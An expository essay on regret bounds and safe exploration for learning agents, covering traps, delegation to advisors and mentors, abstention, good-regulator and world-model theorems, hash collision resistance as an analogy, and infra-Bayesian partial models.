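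A Bayes-optimal agent can decline to explore, because of Orseau's "good enough effect". In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 before some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will always give 0. Each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the risky action in the first round raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt would then be worth at most 0.46, less than the safe action's 0.5, so stopping is optimal given the agent's beliefs. Cohen and colleagues find this behaviour reasonable given what full exploration leads to.

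### Assuming that mistakes are recoverable

The usual way to restore a regret bound is to exclude environments with traps. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* does this with a condition called *recoverability*. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy for the first t − 1 rounds and then switches to the best one. In a recoverable environment, the value it can expect from round t approaches, as t grows, what it would have been if the agent had followed the best policy all along. The two-button environments violate this condition as badly as possible. The expected gap is measured from the agent's current position, so it doesn't count permanent damage from earlier mistakes, but recoverability rules out such damage. The paper proves that in recoverable environments, with suitable discounting, any policy whose expected gap goes to zero also has regret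 that grows more slowly than T.

Another common assumption is that the environment resets at regular intervals, as a video game does. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that some theories get the same effect from how they define regret. They divide time into episodes and compare the agent in each episode with the best policy starting from the agent's current state. An agent that enters a trap in the first episode can have low regret by this measure, because all later episodes begin in the trap. Algorithms that have low regret of this kind in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery or in steering a spaceship, unless the agent can first learn in a simulator that reproduces everything that matters.

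### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy keeps the traps and gives the agent a source of information about them. In each round, the agent either acts or *delegates*, letting an advisor choose the action while it watches. The advisor must be ε-*sane*, which requires two things. It never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, so it never enters a trap. And in every state, with probability greater than ε, it takes an action that is best in the long run. With ε = 0.01, the advisor could choose badly almost 99% of the time, as long as its mistakes are recoverable.

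The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and works out the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks that the advisor might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If so, the action is safe under all of them, because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise the agent delegates. It updates its beliefs on everything it sees, including the advisor's choices, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Discarding hypotheses lets it take small, calculated risks instead of delegating forever.

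With the two buttons, one delegation is enough. The hypotheses are "left is good and the advisor presses left" and "right is good and the advisor presses right". Whichever hypothesis the agent picks, the advisor would never press the button that is good under it if the other hypothesis were true, so the agent delegates. The advisor presses the good button, and the regret is zero.

An agent that always delegated would avoid traps too, but it could never do better than its advisor. Suppose the agent can repeatedly press any of three buttons. One is fatal, one gives a reward of 0.4 and one gives 0.6, and the advisor chooses at random between the two safe ones. An agent that always delegates gets an average of 0.5 per round, which is 0.1 less than the best button gives. Kosoy's agent can learn from the advisor which buttons are safe and then find out for itself which of them gives the higher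 reward.

If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the agent in effect looks about t = 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. Kosoy proves that the agent's total regret is at most of order t^(3/4) and that the number of delegations is of order t^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 100 million rounds gives a regret of one million, or 1% of the maximum, and 100 delegations. The bound holds for every hypothesis on the list, so it is a uniform guarantee.

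The constants are large, however. With two hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.01, the regret bound is below the maximum possible regret only when the horizon exceeds about 4,500 rounds, even if we set an unspecified constant factor to 1. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon has to exceed about 5 × 10¹⁴ rounds. The agent's settings also depend on γ, so the designer has to choose the horizon in advance.

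Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues object that Kosoy's method needs a finite number of states and hypotheses. With finitely many states, an agent can eventually ask about every one, but in the real world it will probably never see exactly the same state twice. They add that updating beliefs over hypotheses is computationally intractable without strong assumptions. A more basic limitation is that the advisor must already know how to avoid every trap. If the advisor knows no better than the agent which button is fatal, the advisor can't be sane in both environments, and the theorem does not apply.

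Cohen and colleagues' own proposal is an agent called Mentee, which works in all computable environments. It defers to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from doing so, and otherwise acts on its current beliefs. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, who need not be close to optimal, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues think a mentor who acts is often more useful than one who only vetoes dangerous actions. People avoid many disastrous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent began one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues reply that guarantees like Mentee's compare the agent with its mentor starting from the agent's current situation, so an earlier catastrophe doesn't count against it.

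### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In each round it sees an input, such as a medical scan, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who has a fixed policy. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken across all rounds. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only by asking.

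The main assumption is *local generalisation*. If the agent uses the action the mentor chose for a similar input, instead of the one the mentor would choose now, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Plaut and colleagues prove that, even under this assumption, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value, if it asks the mentor in a vanishing fraction of rounds.

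The proof divides the range of inputs into small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about any other. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent asks nothing in at least 90% of the sections, and in those it is wrong about half the time. Each mistake has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 40,000. But the agent makes about 450,000 mistakes, which reduces its chance of survival to around 0.001%, while the mentor is certain to survive.

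To prevent this, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, meaning that it has a finite VC dimension, and that the inputs are not too concentrated in any one region. If an opponent chooses the inputs freely, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of complexity for examples that arrive one at a time. The regret and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks a question then go to zero as the number of rounds grows. Therefore, if the agent has a mentor and local generalisation holds, any class that is learnable by these standards when catastrophes are impossible is also learnable when they are possible.

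The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that also have to earn reward, in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible moves and no resets. The mentor and the agent start in the same state and run separately for T rounds, and regret is the difference between their expected total rewards. If the mentor presses the good button and the agent presses the bad one, the agent's regret is nearly T, because this measure includes the reward lost after a catastrophe.

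The agent uses a learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do, and the algorithm improves through occasional random checks. Before the agent follows a prediction, it looks for the most similar earlier state in which it asked the mentor and the mentor took the predicted action. If that state is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor does.

When n numbers describe each state, the regret and the number of questions are both at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 1 this is T^(3/4). Suppose T is 100 million and all constants are 1. With about a million random checks, the agent acts on about 100 wrong predictions. It acts only in familiar states, so each of these mistakes adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the probability of an irreversible error, and the total added probability is at most about 1%. An irreversible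 error can lose at most 100 million in reward, so the expected loss is at most about a million, or 1% of the maximum.

The bounds become much weaker when states are more complicated. For n = 10, reducing both the regret and the questions to 1% takes about 10⁴⁴ rounds. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large n, and suggest that initial recorded data could improve them considerably. They also note that the agent has to measure similarity between states perfectly. This is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. The algorithm also needs too much computation for practical use.

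These results make weaker assumptions about the helper than Kosoy's do, and their guarantees are weaker too. The mentor can be suboptimal or even dangerous, because the agent only has to do about as well as the mentor. If the mentor presses the fatal button, the agent can press it too and have no regret. Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible performance even with a poor advisor, but only if that advisor never enters a trap. The 2024 paper argues that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to build the application.

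### Abstaining instead of asking

A helper may also be unavailable. Liaw and Plaut (2025) argue in *Learning When Not to Learn* that human supervision of every system may become impractical as the number of systems grows, and that an agent may have to stay safe on its own until help arrives. They replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. That policy earns at most 1 per round, but its losses can be arbitrarily large. Its reward is positive on one fully familiar input and changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

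An agent that ignores how unfamiliar an input is can do extremely badly. If very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, then there is a reward function for which every agent that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret.

Caution doesn't always help either. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, L is 1 and every input is 1,000 away from the familiar one. Acting might earn 1 every time, or it might lose 999 every time. Acting even once risks losing 999, while never acting may mean missing out on 1,000. Liaw and Plaut prove that in this situation no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This is the same problem as with the two buttons, even though the agent now has a safe option.

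The positive result applies to inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The agent acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and stops acting in any part of it where the evidence shows that acting is harmful. The region is larger for longer games, which leave more time to make up for a moderate loss. With this strategy, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The bound gets worse if unfamiliar inputs are common, and it depends exponentially on the number of dimensions of the input, so it is useful mainly when that number is small.

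## If only one world is real, why ask for success in others?

Under a uniform guarantee, an agent's failures count even in environments it may never meet. One can object that only its regret in the one environment it will face matters. If arm 1 really is better, "always arm 1" earns as much as any policy could, and its losses in environment B never happen. The running tally loses a little even in environment A. Sometimes, as with the two buttons, no policy can do well in every environment.

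The objection is correct about many useful machines. A program that converts miles to kilometres multiplies by 1.609344 regardless of evidence, because its designer already knew the number. It would be pointless to make the program learn the number, or to ask how it performs in a world where miles are longer.

### Fixed by knowledge or fixed by chance

Suppose two designers each build a machine for the two-armed bandit, and both machines always pull arm 1. The first designer tried each arm 50 times and hard-coded the winner, while the second tossed a coin. The machines are identical, so no test of their behaviour can tell them apart, but we have good reason to prefer the first designer's. If environments A and B are equally likely beforehand, the first designer picks the wrong arm about 2% of the time, giving an expected regret of about 4 over 1,000 rounds, compared with 100 for the second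 designer.

We can trust the first designer's choice because in environment B the trial would probably have favoured arm 2, and the machine would now always pull arm 2. The designer and the machine together carry out explore-first, with the designer exploring before the machine is deployed. A machine can therefore be a good choice for one world without having any guarantee in others, but we trust it because the process that produced it would have produced a different machine in a different world.

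A policy that is right by chance is still right, but somebody has to choose it before knowing whether it is right. The statement "this policy is optimal if arm 1 is better" doesn't help them choose.

### Does evolution make success a coincidence?

This question came up in the discussion below Kosoy's 2018 research agenda for a mathematical theory of agents. Kosoy wanted regret bounds that hold across a class of environments. A critic preferred something more like AIXI, with a suitable prior and no guarantee for a broad class. Kosoy replied that intelligence should be effective, in some sense, in all or most environments. This would help explain why intelligent agents outcompete those that rely on instinct, and why evolution could produce general intelligence in a rather restricted environment.

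The critic saw no need for such a strong property. If an AIXI-like algorithm with some simple prior does well in our world, evolution might produce an animal that runs it, even if the algorithm is good only on average and fails in many other worlds.

Kosoy answered that an agent's success in our world must not be "just a coincidence", because a theory that allowed this would miss part of what intelligence is. People who worry about a hostile AI, for example, expect it to be effective in this universe, not only in hypothetical ones. A simple prior doesn't ensure success either. If an agent finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, it never lifts the arm, so it never learns otherwise.

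The critic first replied that there is no coincidence, because evolution tries many priors and selects among them. In a second reply, the critic conceded part of Kosoy's point. Selection explains why an evolved agent has a good prior, but not why any simple prior does well in our universe. Bayesian theory can't prove that one does. The closest thing to a proof applies to agents with unlimited computing power, which could start out knowing physics if physics is simple enough. The critic knew of no similar argument for agents with limited computing power.

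Elsewhere in the discussion, the critic listed features of our universe, such as the limited reach of most local events, that make many disasters avoidable. Kosoy found these reasonable. She expected evolution to favour a prior that is simple, gives the real environment a high probability and is approximately learnable. If the prior is not approximately learnable, an agent may perform badly even when it gives the real environment a high probability, as in the example of the two buttons.

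Evolution plays the same role in this argument as the first designer's trial. In a different world it would have favoured a different prior, so evolution and the animal together form a process that adapts to its surroundings. The critic's explanation therefore supports Kosoy's claim that success is not a coincidence, but it doesn't show that the animal itself would succeed in most environments. Kosoy also accepts that no agent has a useful regret bound over all computable environments, so "most environments" must refer to a narrower class.

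The more an agent's surroundings change after selection, the more the agent itself has to adapt. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. Street lights can lead them inland. The rule worked well for millions of years, and evolution is too slow to correct it within one turtle's lifetime.

### The program that prints a collision

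Cryptographers have a version of the problem in which the lucky policy is a few lines of code. A *hash function* turns a string of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, such as 160 bits. A *collision* is a pair of different strings with the same fingerprint. Digital signature schemes usually sign a document's fingerprint instead of the document, so a collision could let somebody transfer a signature from one document to another. A hash function is therefore supposed to be *collision resistant*, meaning roughly that collisions are hard to find.

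The obvious definition is that no efficient program outputs a collision. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2006) explains why no hash function of this kind satisfies it. There are more strings of up to 160 bits than 160-bit fingerprints, so at least two of these strings collide, and some short program prints those two. That program finishes almost at once without searching, just as "always arm 1" picks the better arm in environment A without looking for it.

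The hash function SHA-1 dates from 1995, and researchers first published a collision for it in 2017. The program that prints their collision would have been just as short and fast in 1995, but nobody knew how to write it. *A footnote on collision-resistance*, a blog post, explains that calling a function collision resistant means that, as far as anyone can tell, "no human being knows the algorithm".

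The usual fix is to replace the single function with a large family of functions, one for each value of a key. The key is public. The attacker writes a program, then somebody picks a key at random, and the program has to find a collision for the function with that key. A stored collision works for the key it came from and, in a good family, for very few others. If there are 2¹²⁸ keys, no program of reasonable size can store a collision for each. *Multi Collision Resistant Hash Functions and their Applications* (Berman, Degwekar and colleagues, 2017) uses keyed functions for this reason. The order is the same as in a uniform guarantee, with keys in place of environments.

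The one-world objection applies here too, because the hash functions people use in practice have no keys. Rogaway considers two ways of treating SHA-1 as a member of a family. One is to regard a constant inside the function as its key. But NIST, the US agency that published SHA-1, never claimed to have chosen the constant at random, and it doesn't look random. It begins 67452301 EFCDAB89, a simple rearrangement of the sixteen hexadecimal digits. The other way is to imagine that NIST picked SHA-1 itself at random from some collection of functions, but nobody can say what the others are. An attacker wants to publish a collision for the one function NIST specified.

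Rogaway's own solution is to keep the single function and change the theorems. A traditional theorem states that if an efficient attack on a protocol exists, then an efficient program for finding collisions exists. For a function without a key, such a program always exists, so the theorem is trivially true. Rogaway instead asks for an *explicit reduction*, a procedure written out in the proof that turns any attack on the protocol into a way of finding collisions. Anyone who knows how to break the protocol then also knows how to find a collision.

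For example, suppose a program can forge signatures on documents 10% of the time, after requesting genuine signatures on other documents. Rogaway gives two procedures that run this program and supply the signatures it requests. The first finds a collision if the forged document has the same fingerprint as an earlier one. Otherwise, the forgery is a valid signature on a new fingerprint, and the second procedure uses it to break the underlying signature scheme. The probabilities of the two cases add up to 10%, so at least one procedure succeeds at least 5% of the time. Both take only slightly longer to run than the original program.

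The reduction shows only that hashing documents before signing them is safe as long as nobody can find collisions or break the underlying scheme. It gives no evidence that collisions are hard to find. The argument doesn't compare SHA-1 to other functions, so it needs no imaginary worlds. The same approach to agents would start by accepting that an ideal policy for our world exists. A designer can't use that fact without an explicit procedure for finding a good policy from the available evidence.

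Rogaway also describes a way to avoid keys by letting the length of the fingerprint grow. A single program must then find collisions for every length, and a stored collision works for only one. Like other long-run standards, this one can miss practical attacks. A program that stored a collision for every length up to 1,000 bits could attack any function in ordinary use, but it wouldn't count as a successful attack under this definition.

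A later paper, *Multi-Collision Resistance* (Bitansky, Paneth and Kalai, 2018), allows for stored answers. It considers programs that look for many strings with the same fingerprint. Its definition lets a program print the colliding strings it has stored, but requires that no efficient program can find many more than that. The fingerprint function can still be secure if a program with room for ten such strings prints ten, but not if that program could print a million.

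### Is every good regulator a model?

An agent can succeed in one situation by luck, but success in many might show that it knows something about its surroundings. Conant and Ashby (1970) gave an early and influential argument of this kind in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A *regulator* responds to the state of some system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. They concluded that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", meaning that it has the same structure.

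The theorem shows much less. In it, a regulator succeeds if the outcome is as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. Suppose that in some state the regulator chooses at random between two responses with different outcomes. Always choosing the response with the more common outcome would make the results more predictable, so the best regulator can follow a fixed rule that gives one response to each state. Conant and Ashby count this rule as a model.

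In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that the rule could give the same response to every state. Suppose a heater on its low setting keeps a well-insulated room at 20 degrees on both cold and mild nights. "Always low" is then a perfect regulator and, by this definition, a model of the weather. "Always off" also qualifies if the unheated room stays at 5 degrees all winter, because the theorem requires outcomes to be predictable, not desirable. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that such a permissive definition provides no evidence that agents need internal models.

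Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes this assumption and allows random outcomes. John Wentworth made a more substantial repair, which *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* calls the "Gooder Regulator" theorem. His regulator first sees some evidence about the system's state and stores a summary. It then learns which of several games it must play and chooses a response using only the summary and the rules of that game.

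The two-armed bandit shows why the number of games matters. The evidence is a record of past pulls, and the unknown state is whether the environment is A or B. If the only game is choosing an arm, the regulator needs to remember only which arm the record favours. Now add games in which it chooses between a certain payment and a bet that pays 1 in environment A. If the tally is 5 steps towards A, the probability of A is about 88%, and at 6 steps it is about 92%. When the certain payment is 0.90, the regulator should take the payment at 5 steps and the bet at 6, so its summary of the record has to distinguish the two tallies. With enough different payments, the summary has to determine the exact probability of A.

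Wentworth proves the general result under three conditions. The regulator must play every game optimally, and its summary must contain no unnecessary information. The games must also be varied enough that, whenever two pieces of evidence support different beliefs, the best responses to them differ in at least one game. The summary then contains exactly the probabilities that a Bayesian would assign to the possible states. Without the second condition, the summary must still determine these probabilities, but it may contain other information. A constant regulator can be optimal in one game, but not in a set of games that require different responses.

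### Many goals in one world

Richens and colleagues prove a similar result for imperfect agents. Their agent faces only one environment but must pursue many different goals there. This avoids much of the one-world objection, because every test takes place in the real environment.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The probability of each move between states depends only on the current state and action and never changes. The agent can reach every state from every other. A goal is either a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

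The theorem states that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.07 when the agent can handle goals of 100 steps, and about 0.02 for 1,000 steps.

The method is to make the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose arm 1 wins 60% of the time. The agent's first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the arm wins at most 10 of the next 100 pulls or that it wins more than 10. A competent agent chooses "more than 10". As we raise the threshold, the agent's choice switches at around 60, which reveals how often the arm wins. A policy that ignores the goal makes the same choice at every threshold, so at some thresholds it almost always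 fails.

The goals have to involve several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that depends only on the next state even if its choices place no limits on any transition probability. Its choices may show that arm 1 is more likely to win than arm 2, but not whether the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.02 and 0.01.

An experiment suggests that the strict condition on every goal may not be necessary in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The models extracted from them were still accurate on average, and as the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error fell roughly like 1/√n, as in the theorem.

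The theorem is weaker for rare events. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error for a transition with probability 0.001 can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the condition without knowing much about a rare accident. Richens and colleagues also stress that the result shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

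*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. It also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, so the agent can be somewhat less general.

### When the world changes

Two of the same researchers, Richens and Everitt, did require success in other environments in an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Their agent has to keep its regret low after many different changes to the process that generates its data. They prove that such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of that process, and that the model becomes exact as the agent approaches optimal performance.

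Pursuing many goals in an unchanged environment requires less knowledge than this. If a barometer's needle and the weather always change together, an agent only needs to know that they do in order to plan. If somebody holds the needle in place, the agent also needs to know that the weather moves the needle and not the other way round. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

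The "other environments" in this theorem can be our own world after somebody has changed part of it, and an agent used for years is likely to meet some of them. Such an agent faces a single environment only if we count all the possible changes as part of that environment. A constant policy that is right today may then be wrong in the same world later.

### How much does one optimal policy reveal?

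Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask what we can learn from a policy that is optimal for a single goal in a single environment. The environment has n states, which the agent can see, and m actions. Each state has a fixed reward, and at least two rewards differ. The policy picks one action for each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. We start by treating all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely.

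Harwood and colleagues prove that learning which policy is optimal then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This is true whether the agent maximises its total reward over a fixed period, its discounted reward or its long-run average reward.

The proof relies on symmetry. Take any two policies and an environment in which the first is optimal. In each state where the policies choose different actions, swapping the effects of those two actions creates a new environment. The second policy now leads to the same moves as the first did before, so it is optimal in the new environment. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, so each policy's share is 1/mⁿ. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the set of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log m bits of information.

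With ten states and four actions, this comes to 20 bits. A full description of the environment needs 360 separate numbers, so the optimal policy reveals only a small part of that description. It mostly reveals which actions are better than others, rather than how likely their effects are.

The symmetry argument also covers constant policies. With ten states and two actions, "always action 1", like every other policy, is optimal in one of 1,024 environments. Learning that it is optimal gives us 10 bits, even though the policy ignores the state. Somebody who picked it blindly would have one chance in 1,024 of being right, and their choice would carry no information about the environment. Similarly, if environments A and B are equally likely, one designer's machine, based on 50 tries of each arm, carries about 0.85 bits of information about which environment is real, while the other's, based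 on a coin toss, carries none.

Blind luck is therefore a very poor explanation for perfect performance in a large environment. With 100 states and four actions, the chance of picking the optimal policy blindly is less than one in 10⁶⁰. Something almost certainly fitted an optimal policy to such an environment, but it could have been a designer or natural selection rather than the agent's own learning.

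This inference is weaker for policies that are only nearly optimal. If 100 of the 1,024 policies in the smaller example were almost as good as the best, a blind choice would do well about one time in ten. The inference also depends on the prior. Harwood and colleagues' result holds for any prior that treats the actions alike, but a designer often has good reason to favour one of them. A designer who is 99.9% sure that arm 1 is better gains only about 0.01 bits, on average, from learning which arm is optimal. For that designer, "always arm 1" has an expected regret of 0.2 over 1,000 rounds, so building a machine that learns may not be worth the effort.

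## What does a uniform guarantee say about environments outside its class?

A regret bound depends on the assumption that the real environment belongs to the class, and so does a designer's 99.9% confidence that arm 1 is better. If that assumption is false, a policy can meet an excellent uniform bound and still take the wrong action in every round.

### A failure that no bandit triggers

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two actions. The good action loses nothing and the bad one loses 1, whatever the agent observes. After each action, the agent sees a 0 or a 1. The class contains only bandits, so the chance of a 1 depends only on the action just taken. The policy plays the bad action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the good action the first time they break this pattern.

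Suppose that 0 and 1 are equally likely. The policy certainly plays the bad action in round 1. It does so again in round 2 with probability ½, in round 3 with probability ¼, and so on. The expected number of bad plays is

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

In the worst bandit, where a 1 appears about 27% of the time, the policy's expected regret is about 2.15. The policy therefore meets a uniform regret bound of 2.2, however long the game lasts. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, it plays the bad action every round and loses a million in a million rounds.

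A bound of zero would exclude this policy, because "always play the good action" has no regret in any bandit. But no policy can meet a zero bound on a class in which there is something to learn, and a policy with a similar defect can meet almost any looser bound. Suppose the running tally has an extra rule that makes it pull arm 1 forever if the first 100 rounds alternate between losses and wins. In environments A and B this happens with probability at most 0.6¹⁰⁰, so the rule adds less than 10⁻¹⁶ to the regret over a million rounds. In an environment that alternates for 100 rounds, and where only arm 2 gives any reward after that, the amended tally gets no further reward.

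The agent can also fail when the alternating pattern has a little noise. Another version of the policy plays the bad action after n rounds if 0s and 1s are about equally common and at most √n observations repeat the one before. After 10,000 rounds, that limit is 100 repeats, whereas a fair coin would produce about 5,000.

The essay acknowledges that its example is contrived, since it is unclear why anyone would end up with such a policy, but the regret bound does not exclude it. A random failure sequence would hardly matter, because the world would almost never produce it. The dangerous sequences are regular ones that some simple mechanism in the world produces easily, even though they are extremely unlikely in every environment in the class.

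### Larger classes

We could add the alternating world to the class. A two-state machine can produce it, so we could include every environment with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. This class is learnable, and a policy that learns it can't keep playing the bad action while the observations alternate.

A policy with this guarantee can still fail on a sequence outside the larger class. The *square-free* sequence has a 1 in every position whose number is not divisible by a square above 1, such as 4 or 9, and a 0 elsewhere. It begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. A machine with a thousand states can reproduce the first thousand terms, but no finite machine can follow the sequence forever. A policy that plays the bad action only on this sequence therefore has vanishing average regret in every environment of the larger class, but it is wrong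 in every round in a world that produces the sequence.

We could add this world to the class too, but some worlds will always be missing. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points to the no-free-lunch theorems, which prevent an agent from treating all environments as equally likely, or even as possible. An agent also can't store an exact model of a larger world that contains it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a related difficulty with two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to it. If one player uses such a strategy, the other's assumption is false.

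### How far Bayes-optimality helps

A Bayes-optimal policy has to satisfy more than a regret bound, and in one case this keeps it from ever playing the bad action, even when the true sequence of observations comes from outside the class. Suppose the agent knows that its actions don't affect what it observes, and its prior gives every finite sequence of observations positive probability. If its policy played the bad action after some history, switching to the good action there would lower its expected loss, so the policy would not be optimal.

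The guarantee fails if the prior includes environments where actions affect observations. Suppose the agent now loses 10 for each 1 it observes, and still loses 1 each time it plays the bad action. Its actions don't actually affect the observations, but the observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising 1,000 zeros if the agent plays the bad action until round 1,000. When the zeros fail to arrive, a new message promises 10,000 zeros for playing it until round 10,000. Under a suitable prior, such messages are very unlikely unless they are true, and the agent keeps assigning the latest one a probability of one half.

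The agent then gives up 1 per round for an expected later gain of 5. This is worthwhile as long as discounting between round t and round 10t reduces the gain by less than a factor of five. An agent that looks about a million rounds ahead keeps complying until roughly round 179,000. None of its hypotheses involves a trap, so the class is learnable.

A more natural prior might avoid this. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that if every second bit of a sequence is 0, a version of Solomonoff's predictor eventually becomes almost certain of those zeros, even if no program can compute the other bits. When the essay appeared, nobody knew whether the predictor would also learn the right frequency if every second bit were random and 0 only 80% of the time.

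### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

People can learn that a hot stove burns without modelling the weather. One way to give an agent this ability is to let each hypothesis describe only part of the world. Such hypotheses are called *robust*, *imprecise* or *infra-Bayesian*. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities can describe how objects move when the robot pushes them, but the people in the house may change their behaviour in ways that no fixed distribution captures.

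In their framework, a *model* M assigns to each action a set M(a) of probability distributions over observations. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. In each round an opponent may pick any distribution in the set, taking into account everything that has happened so far. The value that an action guarantees is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. Write V(M) for the highest guaranteed value of any action. The regret of a policy π against M over T rounds is

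REG(π, M, T) = max over environments consistent with M of [T × V(M) − expected total reward of π].

The agent now has to earn what someone who knew only M could have guaranteed, instead of matching the best policy for the true environment.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. In every round, an unknown mechanism sets new win probabilities, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The worst-case win probability is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so V(M) is 0.4. The policy "always arm 2" has no regret against this model, even if arm 1 happens to win 70% of the time and arm 2 only 40%. Ordinary regret would then be 300 over 1,000 rounds.

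A constant policy is optimal here because the class contains a single model. If we add a second model with the two ranges swapped, "always arm 2" has a regret of 100 against it over 1,000 rounds. A learner can do well against both models by pulling the arm with the higher average so far and trying the other one more and more rarely. Under the first model, an opponent could make arm 1 give rewards often at first and less often later. But the learner switches to arm 2 once arm 1's average falls below arm 2's, which is about 0.4 or more in the long run, so arm 1 has still averaged about 0.4 per pull by then.

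Vague and precise models can belong to the same class, and several can be true of the same environment. Environment A, where the arms win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, is consistent with the vague model. If the class also contains the precise model of A, low regret against that model requires the agent to earn nearly 0.6 per round in A. The vague model still guarantees about 0.4 in environments that fit no precise model in the class.

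This also handles the original alternating example, where observations incur no loss, if we add a model that allows any observations. Under this model, the good action guarantees zero loss, while the policy that fails on alternation loses 1 in every round against an opponent who alternates. That policy's regret is therefore T, and any useful bound excludes it. The added model is consistent with every sequence of observations, including the square-free one.

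A more familiar remedy is *agnostic* learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and compares the agent with the best policy on a given list. Kosoy and Pathak point out that in bandits, regret can grow with the square root of the list's length. With a million policies and a million rounds, the bound equals the largest possible loss, ignoring constants. For infinite lists, such guarantees are often impossible.

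### Regret bounds for partial models

Appel and Kosoy reduce the problem to estimation. In each round, the agent has an estimate of what every action leads to. The estimate is close to a model if its predictions lie near distributions that the model allows. Distance is measured only from the estimate to the model, so a vague model that allows everything in the estimate is at distance zero. Observations that fit the estimate can't refute such a model.

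The *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient*, dec(ε), measures how much the agent may have to lose in one round to models that it can't yet rule out. It compares each model's guaranteed value with the reward that the estimate predicts, for models whose average squared distance from the estimate is at most ε². The agent randomises its actions to make the largest such shortfall as small as possible, and dec(ε) is the result for the least favourable estimate. (Models further away also count, but with less weight.) The main theorem gives an algorithm with

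regret ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total squared error of the estimates, and α limits the total amount by which the predicted rewards exceed the actual ones. Each limit may fail with probability δ.

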